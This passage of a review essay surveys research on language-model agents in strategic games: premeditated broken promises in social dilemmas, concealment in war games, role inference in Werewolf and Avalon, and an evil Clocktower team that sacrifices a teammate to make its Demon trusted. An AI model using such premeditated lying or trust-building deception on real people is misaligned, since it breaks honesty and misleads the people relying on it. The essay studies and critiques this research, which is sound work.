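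Kimi-K2 behaved very differently as Turkey against o3's Russia. It gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, but Russia kept attacking. When Turkey was nearly finished, o3 offered it an "honourable exit" and promised not to pester it in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted and passed on information about Italy. Duffy and colleagues think Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent, but the difference could also be due to playing another country in a much weaker position.

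### Plans, announcements and actions

Recording what a model plans before it speaks can help separate betrayal from a change of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six simple games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down its intended action and planned announcement. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose its final action after seeing them all. Afterwards, they saw the results and rated how much they trusted each other.

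An agent breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. The researchers call this premeditated if the announcement also differed from the private plan:

$$\text{premeditation rate}=\frac{\text{broken announcements that also differed from the plan}}{\text{all broken announcements}}.$$

In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. If an agent announces the cheap meal while planning to order the expensive one, and then does, its deception is premeditated. If it plans and announces the cheap meal but changes its mind after hearing the others and orders the expensive one, it has broken its commitment on impulse.

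In the conditions with the most broken commitments, more than 90% of them were premeditated. How often a model broke its commitments depended heavily on the game. In groups where every player was the same model, GPT-5.2 broke its commitments 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%, and Claude's from 0% to 61.9%. The 0% and 98.6% come from different models, although Shi and colleagues describe the same model as going from perfect honesty to near-total deviation.

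GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its broken commitments there were premeditated. It may have been reacting to others' offers to volunteer, much as CICERO could make a sincere promise and then find a better move.

Breaking an announced commitment does not always hurt anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive meal raises a diner's score by 3.8 points but lowers each of the other four diners' scores by 1.2. Each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents broke their commitments by ordering the expensive meal and got 2 points each. Llama agents broke theirs just as often, but by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99 points.

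Greater honesty didn't always bring more cooperation either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma, both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meal truthfully. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they were still getting only 2 points each.

In mixed groups, a single Llama agent scored well below the other models. It averaged 0.82 points with four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. If the others always ordered the expensive meal, these scores imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

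Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. This would explain why Llama did even worse when it spoke last and had heard everyone else's announcements. But in the all-Llama groups, the agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which seems inconsistent with treating announcements as commitments. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap meal, which was a disadvantage given what the other models ordered.

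The private plans are better evidence of intent than Diplomacy orders alone, but the experiment may have encouraged premeditation. The researchers tell each agent to maximize its outcome and ask it separately what it will do and what it will say, which could prompt a model to consider saying something different from what it plans to do. They also show the agent its plan again before its announcement and its final action, which makes the plan easier to follow. They acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the model's choice.

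Their companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much less sign of deliberate deception. It tested nine models in single-round versions of the same games, without asking for a plan first. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. A language model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most of the nine models usually did not acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

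However, the researchers had assigned the promises, so the models were breaking commitments they had not chosen. A model could reasonably treat such a promise as a detail of the scenario and look for the best move. It could also notice the conflict without writing about it. Together, the two studies suggest that how deliberate a model's promise-breaking looks depends partly on whether researchers ask it to plan what to say.

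In richer simulations, too, models did not always do what they said they would. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models declared an intended action each turn before choosing their actual one. Claude and GPT-5.2 took the declared action 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini 50% of the time.

A model can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, models mentioned building a missile silo much less often than other routine actions, though nobody had told them to hide it. They announced 48% of launches. Their silence about silos may have been concealment, but the researchers do not claim that the pattern proves it.

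### Bargaining when preferences are hidden

In the six games above, every player knows what the others stand to gain. In many negotiations, a player also has to work out what the other side wants. Suppose two agents are dividing some food and water. One values all the food at 8 points and all the water at 2, while the other has the opposite values. Splitting everything equally gives each agent 5 points, but if they discover each other's preferences, each can take what it values more and get 8.

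Hidden preferences also give the agents a reason to lie. The first agent could pretend that it badly needs water, then reluctantly give up three quarters of it in return for all the food. It would get 8.5 points and leave the other with 6. The second agent might accept, since 6 is more than it would get from an equal split. To avoid being misled, the second agent would have to judge whether the first actually wants what it demands or hopes to trade it away.

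Li and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kwon and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well across 35 negotiation tasks but had trouble with subjective judgments and with adapting its strategy. Both weaknesses would make it harder to recognize a false demand for water. But GPT-4 is several generations older than the models of late 2026, so its results are a poor guide to current models' performance.

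## How well do language-model agents work out who is hiding what?

Language-model agents identify hidden opponents more often than random guessing would, but in many tests only slightly more often, and they don't reliably act on what they work out. Training helps, and so does having a separate program do the deduction. Discussion can also help if the players don't simply repeat what the first speaker said.

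### Learning from past games

DeepRole, a 2019 Avalon program, learned by self-play. It inferred roles only from votes and mission results because its games had no conversation. A language model can also use what players say, but it has to pick out the few remarks that reveal something about roles from a long discussion.

In 2023, Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues tried to solve this problem in Werewolf without training the model. Before each turn, their agent retrieved earlier messages that seemed relevant, wrote a short reflection on what they implied, and looked up what had worked in similar situations in past games.

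Written lessons from past games can also make agents worse at detecting hidden roles. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had groups of 8 to 100 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents play Mafia repeatedly. After each game, every agent saw all the roles and rewrote several hundred words of private strategy notes, which it received at the start of the next game. The researchers later compared notes revised over sixty games with blank notes, dealing the same roles to both groups. With blank notes, the citizens won 31 of 40 games. Groups were worse at catching the mafia with each of the six sets of inherited notes, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them.

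The mafia also had notes, so the citizens may still have learned something. But the notes led citizens to drop a habit that had been exposing the mafia, which mattered a great deal on the first day.

### Considering how others will hear a message

An agent that reasons only about who is evil may reveal its own role in the process. To address this, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues introduced recursive contemplation (ReCon) in 2023, a method of prompting a language model to play Avalon in two passes. In the first pass, which calls for first-order beliefs, the model infers the other players' roles and drafts a message. In the second, which calls for second-order beliefs, it reasons about how the others would interpret the draft and revises it.

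Recursive contemplation (ReCon) seems to improve role inference slightly. *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several Werewolf agents, all built on Qwen2.5-72B. An agent that only reasoned before acting named 22.4% of the other players' roles correctly, and one that used ReCon named 25.8%.

Agents can also use the second pass on other players, to work out what a suspect wants the listener to believe. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyze 1,000 rounds of Avalon, once with this two-pass method and once by alternating between reasoning and checking the evidence. A second model, which could see the true roles, chose the two-pass analysis as better in 63.9% of cases. But the other method scored slightly higher on the researchers' checklist, at 3.9 points out of 4 against 3.8, so neither method was clearly better.

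### Keeping a probability for every role

Neither method gives the agent a stable record of whom it suspects. Gao and colleagues keep one outside the language model, in the table of role probabilities mentioned earlier. A program updates the table after each claim, vote or death, and the language model receives a summary before it acts.

For each event, the program adds an amount to the log-odds of a player having a certain role:

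$$\ln\frac{b'}{1-b'}=\ln\frac{b}{1-b}+w\,d\,c.$$

Here $b$ is the old probability and $b'$ is the new one. The weight $w$ depends on the kind of event, $d$ is the direction in which the event points, and $c$ is how credible the observer finds its source.

Suppose a villager in the nine-player game has no information yet. Three of the other eight players are wolves, so each has a 37.5% chance of being one. Player 5 then claims to be the seer and says that player 3 is a wolf. Gao and colleagues have not published their weights, so take $w=1.5$ and $d=1$ for illustration. If the villager finds player 5 fairly credible, with $c=0.8$, the program adds 1.2 to the log-odds for player 3:

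$$\ln\frac{0.375}{0.625}+1.2=-0.51+1.2=0.69,$$

which is a probability of about 67%. If the villager already distrusts player 5 and $c$ is only 0.2, the probability rises to just 45%. The claim also changes the table's entries for player 5, who is now more likely to be the seer but also more likely to be a wolf pretending to be the seer.

Adding 1.2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Under Bayes' rule, this means the program assumes that a wolf is about 3.3 times as likely as a villager to receive such an accusation. Gao and colleagues chose the actual weights by hand instead of estimating them from games, so the table's accuracy depends on their guesses about how players behave. The program also reads a list of events instead of the conversation, so it misses a weak excuse or a sudden change of tone.

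### Handing the deduction to another program

Some deductions follow directly from the rules, and small language models can get even these wrong. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five Avalon players, two of them evil. A team of Alice and Bob fails its mission, and so does a team of Carol and Dave. An evil player on a team makes it fail 70% of the time. The task is to work out how likely each player is to be evil.

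Each failed team must include an evil player, and there are only two evil players, so each team has exactly one. That leaves four possible pairs: Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, or Bob and Dave. Each pair would produce the two failures with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the four pairs are equally likely. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each have a 50% chance of being evil, and Eve cannot be evil.

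The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to clear Eve. The sample answer gives each of the five players a 50% chance of being evil, which implies an average of 2.5 evil players, but the game has exactly two. Larger models solved the puzzle, but Rahimirad and colleagues found that they too had trouble in longer games with conversation.

The researchers' agent, GRAIL, infers who is evil using a factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities with rules such as "exactly two players are evil." A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 online games without their conversations, estimates how suspicious each player's record of teams, votes and missions is. The language model reads the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL converts this into a starting probability slightly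 above or below 50%, then combines it with the neural network's estimates and the rules.

In the puzzle, suppose the language model finds Alice's excuses unconvincing and GRAIL sets her starting probability of being evil at 60%, leaving the others at 50%. An exact calculation then gives Alice a 60% chance of being evil and Bob 40%. Eve stays at zero whatever anyone says about her, because the chat cannot override the rules.

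Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL in six-player games without Merlin or other special roles. Four copies of each agent played the good side in 80 games, 20 against each of four kinds of evil team. GRAIL won 60 games, while ReCon, using the same language model, GPT-4.1, won 34. The full DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, won 57, so GRAIL roughly matched it while writing less than a tenth as much text. GRAIL also won 67% of its games against novice human players.

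GRAIL's advantage over ReCon may come partly from its rule for choosing teams, and not only from better beliefs. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if its table gives every member a better than even chance of being good. ReCon's language model can vote for a team that includes someone it suspects.

### Rewarding correct guesses

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can improve role inference directly. Earlier researchers studying Werewolf used it mainly to choose among actions that a language model had suggested. Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded their agent, CaM-Wolf, with a point for each correct guess about another player's role and subtracted a point for each wrong one.

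The training program also checks whether the agent relied on the evidence it cited. Suppose the agent correctly names Tom as a wolf, citing his defense of Anna and his later change of vote. The program deletes the changed vote from the game record and has the agent guess again. If the guess is still "wolf," the vote apparently made no difference, and the agent loses half a point for citing it. It also loses half a point if deleting something it had not cited changes the guess.

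This check discourages made-up explanations, but it can also penalize good ones. If Tom's defense of Anna and his changed vote are each enough to give him away, deleting either one leaves the guess unchanged, and the agent loses a point even though both reasons are sound.

After training on 3,000 speaking turns from games between copies of Qwen2.5-72B, CaM-Wolf identified 32.6% of roles correctly, up from 22.4%. Playing the village side against wolves that used the original model, it won 26 of 50 games, while the untrained agent won 12. The evidence check's contribution is unclear, because against wolves that used GPT-4o, CaM-Wolf won 19 of 50 games as the village and a version trained without the check won 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

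### Judging the guesses against a baseline

CaM-Wolf's accuracy of 32.6% is probably no better than what players would get by always guessing "villager". Three of the seven players in these games were plain villagers, so if every player had guessed "villager" for each of the other six, 18 of the 42 guesses would have been right, or 43%. The exact figure depends on which players Zhang and colleagues included. CaM-Wolf did at least try to tell the roles apart, and training helped it do so.

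The 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues has a similar problem. In 200 games where every player had the table, the table's top suspect was a wolf 68.6% of the time, but that figure includes the tables of the wolves, who know who their partners are. In another 150 games, only the good side had the table, and the top suspect was a wolf 49.3% of the time. Picking one of the other eight players at random would be right 37.5% of the time, so the table improved on chance by about 12 percentage points.

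Recent general models do much better in artificial Avalon games. Saad and colleagues tested whether models could name both evil players among four candidates, which a random guess would do one time in six. In 25 games, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 18 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12 times. A model with only 8 billion parameters, trained by the researchers on 225 similar games, also succeeded 18 times. With so few games, the order of the top three could easily change if the test were repeated.

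Those games were probably easier than real ones. Language models wrote all the dialogue, using assigned tactics that depended partly on the speaker's role. Evil players might be assigned "reverse accusations" or "gaslighting", while skilled good players shared evidence. In 20 games between people, the trained model named both evil players only 35% of the time, though there it had to pick the two from five candidates, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

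Deciding whether a single message is deceptive is harder still. Clay and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify 2,384 messages from the same 20 human games. Adding the earlier conversation raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 69.5%, mostly because the model answered "truthful" more often. Calling every message truthful would have scored 82%. The average of the model's accuracy on truthful and deceptive messages hardly changed, from 52.0% to 52.5%, where 50% is chance.

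### Comparing models with skilled players

Most of these studies use games between language models. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses more than 80 televised Werewolf games with 48 human players. The researchers stopped each game at important moments, gave the model the public information available at that point, and asked it to vote and to name the players on the opposing side. They compared its vote with that of the best player on the winning team, and its list of opponents with the true roles.

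| Model | Matched the best player's vote | Identified opponents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.364 | 0.496 |

DeepSeek-R1 voted like the experts slightly more often than GPT-5 did, but was much worse at identifying opponents. GPT-5-nano identified opponents better than DeepSeek-R1 but rarely voted like the experts. Ranking these models by votes alone would therefore give quite different results from ranking them by how well they identified opponents.

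Matching an expert's vote is an odd measure of understanding, because the expert may have been a wolf voting against an innocent player, or may have had private information the model lacked, such as the result of a seer's check. Still, good players sometimes vote against their own beliefs, and this measure allows for that, while scoring votes by whether they hit a wolf would count such votes as errors.

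Song and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about what the expert did next, each with nine options. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, answering 72% of all questions correctly and 62% of those about other players' roles. Questions about roles were the hardest across all 15 models, which answered about 44% of them correctly on average. Questions about deception and about weighing alternative actions were only slightly easier. When the researchers replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, the combined voting and identification scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by about 7% in relative terms. Those models may have treated other players' demands as instructions. The summaries hardly helped GPT-5. All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how their successors would do.

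### Why a correct vote need not show an accurate belief

Suppose three of four accused players are wolves. One villager gives each of the four a 75% chance of being a wolf, and another gives each a 99% chance. Both vote to execute all four, so their votes are equally accurate. Their beliefs are not. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a wolf and 0 for anyone else:

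$$\frac{3(0.25)^2+(0.75)^2}{4}=0.188,\qquad \frac{3(0.01)^2+(0.99)^2}{4}=0.245.$$

Lower scores are better. The first villager is well calibrated, meaning that players she considers 75% likely to be wolves turn out to be wolves 75% of the time. The second scores barely better than 0.25, the score for giving every player a 50% chance of being a wolf.

Overconfidence may not change an agent's vote, but it can change riskier decisions. A witch with one dose of poison might save it if she is 75% sure a player is a wolf, but use it if she is 99% sure. Votes also don't always show what an agent believes. An agent can vote correctly by copying the majority without forming a belief of its own, and a wolf may vote against its partner to look innocent.

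Gao and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.160 for their table, but this average, too, includes the wolves. A good player who knew only that three of the other eight players were wolves would give each a 37.5% chance of being one and score 0.234. A wolf who knew every player's team would score 0. Six such good players and three such wolves would average 0.156, so 0.160 is about what one would expect if the table gave the good players no information beyond the number of wolves.

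Another measure from the study suggests that the good side learned little. When only the good side had the table, the probability it gave to a player being a wolf was, on average, just 4.3 percentage points higher for actual wolves than for everyone else. This makes it less likely that the good side's win rate nearly doubled because it had better information about roles.

### When discussion helps

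Discussion should help the majority by pooling its evidence, but it also gives the minority a chance to mislead everyone. Huang and Xiao separated these effects by varying whether and how agents talked while keeping role assignments the same. In some games, agents wrote their statements at the same time and then read them. In others they spoke in turn, and in the rest they only voted.

The researchers compared each vote with one that ignores roles. If $m$ of the $n$ living players are mafia, such a vote hits one with probability $m/n$. They described a group's actual chance, $q$, by how far it departs from this:

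$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{m}{n-m}+\theta.$$

A positive $\theta$ means that the group finds the mafia more often than chance. With 46 players and five mafia, having players write statements simultaneously raised $\theta$ by 0.62 compared with silence. Starting from chance, that would raise the probability of picking a mafia member on the first day from 10.9% to 18.5%. The gain per vote is modest but adds up over many days, and the citizens won 70% of games instead of 29%.

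The researchers compared nine combinations of player and mafia numbers, with 8 to 46 players. Groups that made statements simultaneously did better than silent groups in all nine, but groups that spoke in turn did better in only three. Silent groups often did worse than chance because the mafia could still coordinate their votes and choose whom to kill at night.

The order of speaking mattered because agents copied each other. In their first games, before they had written any notes, 91% of citizens opened the discussion by saying that they were citizens, but only 30% of the mafia did. The claim was cheap talk, but it was informative because so few of the mafia made it. With 16 players and three mafia, a citizen would start by giving each of the others a 20% chance of being mafia. For a player who doesn't make the claim, Bayes' rule raises this to

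$$\frac{0.2\times0.70}{0.2\times0.70+0.8\times0.09}=66\%.$$

The first vote picked a mafia member in 13 of 23 games when everyone wrote at once, about three times the rate expected by chance, but in only one of 23 when players spoke in turn. Mafia members claimed to be citizens 2% of the time when they had heard nobody else do so, and 39% of the time when they had heard three such claims. Across all the games with turn-taking, 49% of later statements named the first speaker, who had nobody to copy, and the group executed that player 1.66 times as often as chance would predict.

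Agreement among agents was a poor sign of accuracy. At least three quarters of the votes went to one player on about 13% to 14% of days, whether agents spoke in turn or wrote their statements independently. These lopsided votes targeted the mafia 2.53 times as often as chance when the statements were independent, but only 1.08 times as often when agents spoke in turn. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both had their agents speak in turn, so their results may understate what the same models could infer from independent statements.

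The cue soon became less useful. By the second or third game, only 21% of citizens said they were citizens, and the rate later settled at 13%. Almost no mafia members made the claim by then, so anyone who did was very probably innocent. But most citizens were also silent about their role, so in the example above, silence would raise the chance that a player is mafia only from 20% to about 22%.

Citizens may have stopped saying they were citizens because it put them in danger. The mafia killed those who claimed to be citizens 1.37 times as often as chance would predict. They also tended to kill citizens who had voted for a mafia member that day. In a version with a detective, they killed the detective the night after it revealed itself in 40 of 46 cases. Yet most of the agents' early notes gave no advice about claiming to be a citizen, and citizens stopped doing so even when their own notes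 didn't mention it. Huang and Xiao could not rule out that having notes of any kind was enough to change the agents' opening statements.

More talk did not always help agents find the mafia. With 70 players, agents could not fit every statement into their context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and those that read eight statements a day did worse than silent agents. With 46 players, reading eight statements a day seemed to help slightly, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The 70-player result comes from a single group that played 40 games in a row. All the main experiments used one small model with extended reasoning turned off, so other models may well behave differently.

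### Whom to believe

Huang and Xiao could see what agents said and how they voted, but not how a particular message changed the agents' suspicions. Yang, Wu and colleagues measured this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), using 1,224 messages from 200 Werewolf games between language models. In each message, one player accused another or voiced a suspicion. They showed the game to 40 open-weight models from the viewpoint of a player on the village side. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a wolf), then read the message and reported how far each rating should move.

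Before seeing an accusation, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated real wolves 0.8 points more suspicious than villagers. For models with more than 10 billion parameters, the gap was about 1.3 points. A direct accusation then raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. It also made the models trust the accuser more.

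When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose by almost the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to consider that the accuser might be mistaken or lying. But the models could not see the accuser's role, so they had no reason to treat accusations from two equally trusted players differently. Their main mistake may have been to trust the wolf in the first place.

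Trusting players more just because they accuse someone is harder to justify, since wolves make accusations too. Larger models handled this better when they already distrusted the accuser. When a wolf they already distrusted accused someone, models with at least 30 billion parameters became 0.47 points more suspicious of the wolf and slightly less suspicious of the target, while the smallest models became more trusting of the wolf. The study included no models above 120 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones.

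### Predicting a player and adapting to one

An agent could identify every wolf and still play as if it knew nothing. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behavior literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that behavior functional theory of mind. They argue that most tests measure only literal theory of mind. Testing prediction is usually enough for people, because people who can predict an opponent's next move normally use the prediction, but a language model can predict the move without using the prediction.

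The researchers measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not responding in the best way to the other players:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^*-r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is the reward it would have received with the best response. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which earns a point every round. Choosing at random earns nothing on average, so its regret is 1 point per round.

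| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's move almost every time, yet did hardly better than random play. Its own moves were hard to predict, but it failed to exploit a predictable opponent. The researchers used separate prompts for predictions and moves, so a model could predict correctly without taking that prediction into account when it chose a move.

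These models are several years old, and current ones could probably handle an opponent that never changes its move. But researchers still find the same gap in harder games. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as part of a wider "knowing-doing gap." *DialToM* (2026) tries to test both abilities with separate tasks for inferring what speakers think and forecasting where their conversation will go. But forecasting is still prediction, so the second task doesn't fully test whether a model would adapt its own behavior.

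### Do stated beliefs drive actions?

Language models often fail to choose the action that their own beliefs favor. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the beliefs that models reported and the beliefs that researchers could detect in their internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to push a model toward a belief, its actions changed only slightly. Telling the model its beliefs before it acted did not consistently improve its play. Some of its mistakes came from a bias toward certain answer letters, regardless of which action each letter stood for.

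*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of poker agents, found that the agents nearly always carried out the decision they stated, but that this decision often did not follow from their reasoning. A Werewolf agent with this problem might list good reasons to suspect Tom, but then announce that it will vote for Anna and do so.

Wolves account for part of the low agreement between the table and the agents' actions in the audit by Gao and colleagues. A wolf's table correctly lists its partners as the top suspects, and the wolf has good reason not to vote for them. When only the wolves had the table, their actions matched its top suspect 9.2% of the time. When only the good side had it, their actions matched 37.0% of the time, well above the 12.5% expected from random choices among eight players. The good players may sometimes have reached the same conclusion without the table,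 however.

The witch's decisions suggest that the table also affected when players acted. Without the table, witches used poison in 29 of 200 games and poisoned a good player 22 times. With it, they used poison in 11 games and poisoned a good player four times. They poisoned a wolf seven times either way, so the table seems to have made them more cautious without reducing their successes. The numbers are small, but they are better evidence than the change in win rate that the table influenced decisions.

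Gao and colleagues also tried telling agents more firmly to follow the table. Agreement rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side won 36.2% of 80 games instead of 41.2%, a difference well within chance. Following the table more closely is unlikely to help much when the table barely separates wolves from villagers. GRAIL's fixed rule for approving teams draws on stronger evidence than any vote or speech in Werewolf, because a failed Avalon mission proves that someone on the team is evil.

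## How well do language-model agents deceive other players and win their trust?

Language models can deceive each other well enough to win hidden-role games, and the newest ones can carry out a deception as a team. It is much less clear whether they deceive better than people do, because few researchers have had people and models play in the same game. Win rates are also a poor measure of a model's skill at deception, since a model that lies badly can still win if its opponents are easily fooled.

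### Mafia transcripts from people and models

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people. They asked another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to identify the two mafia members from each game's transcript, and took a lower success rate as evidence of better deception.

Each GPT-4o game had two mafia members and eight bystanders. The players talked for two and a half minutes a day before voting someone out. They could speak at any time, as people do, because the program repeatedly prompted each agent to either send a message or wait. Kao and colleagues copied the rules of the human games, which came from *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022). They had the detector guess from the transcript up to the end of each day, after removing the roles revealed when players were voted out.

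| Transcript up to | Found at least one, GPT-4o games | Found at least one, human games | Found both, GPT-4o games | Found both, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% | 46.4% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Day 2 | 51.4% | 57.1% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Day 3 | 68.8% | 73.9% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 62.5% | 22% | 12.5% |
| All days | 52.3% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

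The numbers don't support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceived better than people. Across all days, the detector found at least one mafia member in 58 of 111 GPT-4o transcripts and 51 of 87 human ones. This gap of about six percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which would be about seven points even if the transcripts were independent. They aren't, because the same game appears up to four times. Part of the gap also comes from the human games having slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. The detector beat random guessing by 14.5 points on the GPT-4o games and 18.3 on the human ones. The reversal on day 4 is also weak evidence, since only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games lasted that long.

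The transcripts also differed greatly in length. An average GPT-4o game contained roughly 29,500 words (about 269 messages of 110 words each), while an average human game contained about 430. The researchers doubt that the length overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days of the game. But each new day also adds votes and deaths, so accuracy could rise even if the detector missed a lot in the longer transcripts.

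A larger gap would still be hard to interpret. The detector has to tell the mafia apart from the bystanders, so the result also depends on how the bystanders talk. If GPT-4o's bystanders fill the chat with long, generic remarks about voting patterns, a mafia member can hide by doing the same. The detector also made some bad inferences. In one game, it accused a bystander named Elliot partly because Elliot had accused and voted against River, who was in the mafia. The researchers attribute this to the mafia's subtlety, but it looks more like a mistake by GPT-4-Turbo.

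Fooling a reader of transcripts is also different from fooling another player. A player can question a suspect, notice who avoids answering, and compare the suspect's public and private statements. The mafia also choose their words to influence the other players rather than a detector that reads the chat afterwards.

Games that mix people and models would be a better test. Kao and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which Z. Xu, Yu and colleagues compared the win rates of people and a trained agent in Werewolf. The players had to speak in turn, which may have favored the agent. GRAIL's wins against novices in Avalon aren't evidence of skill at deception, because GRAIL played on the good side and its task was to detect deception. The best evidence on whether an agent can win people's trust still comes from CICERO, whose attempts to persuade people succeeded about half as often as other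 people's attempts did. CICERO is much older than the models of late 2026, so its results are weak evidence of how well those models would do as werewolves against human players.

### Clocktower Bench

The newest models have mostly played against each other. In the 386 games behind Patel's Clocktower Bench rankings, the good team consisted of copies of one model and the evil team of copies of another. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

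Elo is a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. For a gap of 430 points, the expected win rate is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-430/400}}=\frac{1}{1+0.084}=0.92.$$

Astra's rating lead over Opus 4.6 implies that it would win about 92% of their games. According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language report on the project (Blanco, 2026), Astra was also 580 points above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March, which implies a 97% win rate. GPT-5.4 was therefore about 150 points below Opus 4.6, so within six months OpenAI's models went from an implied loss rate of about 70% against Opus 4.6 to an implied win rate of 92%.

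These ratings don't show how well the models would do against people, because Elo measures players only relative to each other. They also combine results from the good and evil teams. Blanco reports that OpenAI's models gained their advantage on the good team, where they were more skeptical of isolated evidence, and that they were almost equal to Anthropic's on the evil team. Astra's 92% may therefore come more from resisting deception than from deceiving others.

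### The minion who volunteered to die

In one game Patel describes, a team of models built trust in a player who didn't deserve it. Copies of Astra played the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Harper was the Demon, and Alex was one of the minions, the evil players who protect the Demon. Alex's character was the Baron, whose power keeps helping the evil team after the Baron dies.

Alex began by privately suggesting that his teammate Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good character who can learn the character of an executed player. The reason Alex gave concerned a second-order belief, namely what the good team would think of Harper after learning Alex's character.

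Harper then claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives information about who might be evil, and accused Alex. This led the good players to suspect Alex, who was in fact evil. They had less reason to change their minds about Harper, since anyone can make that claim and accuse someone.

The good team executed Alex. A good player who really was the Undertaker later learned Alex's character and announced it: "Alex was the Baron. So Harper's ping was real." (A ping is a tip from a player's character power.) After the announcement, the good players were nearly certain, correctly, that Alex had been evil, but they also wrongly believed that Harper was an honest Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player in the game and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

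The Undertaker should not have concluded that Harper was honest just because Harper's accusation against Alex was correct. An Investigator might know that Alex was evil, but Alex's teammates would know it too. How much the accusation should count in Harper's favor depends on how often an evil player would sacrifice a partner.

Suppose the good players at first think Harper's claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an honest Investigator would accuse a real minion half the time. If they expect a lying Demon to accuse a real minion only 5% of the time, such an accusation raises the odds that Harper is honest to 10 to 1 (0.5 to 0.05), a probability of 91%. If they expect it 25% of the time, the probability is 67%. Opponents who have seen the trick before should therefore be harder to fool with it.

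Harper lied about being the Investigator, but the accusation against Alex was true, and so was the Undertaker's report confirming it. The good team could have checked every statement about Alex without finding anything wrong.

### Planting a conclusion in advance

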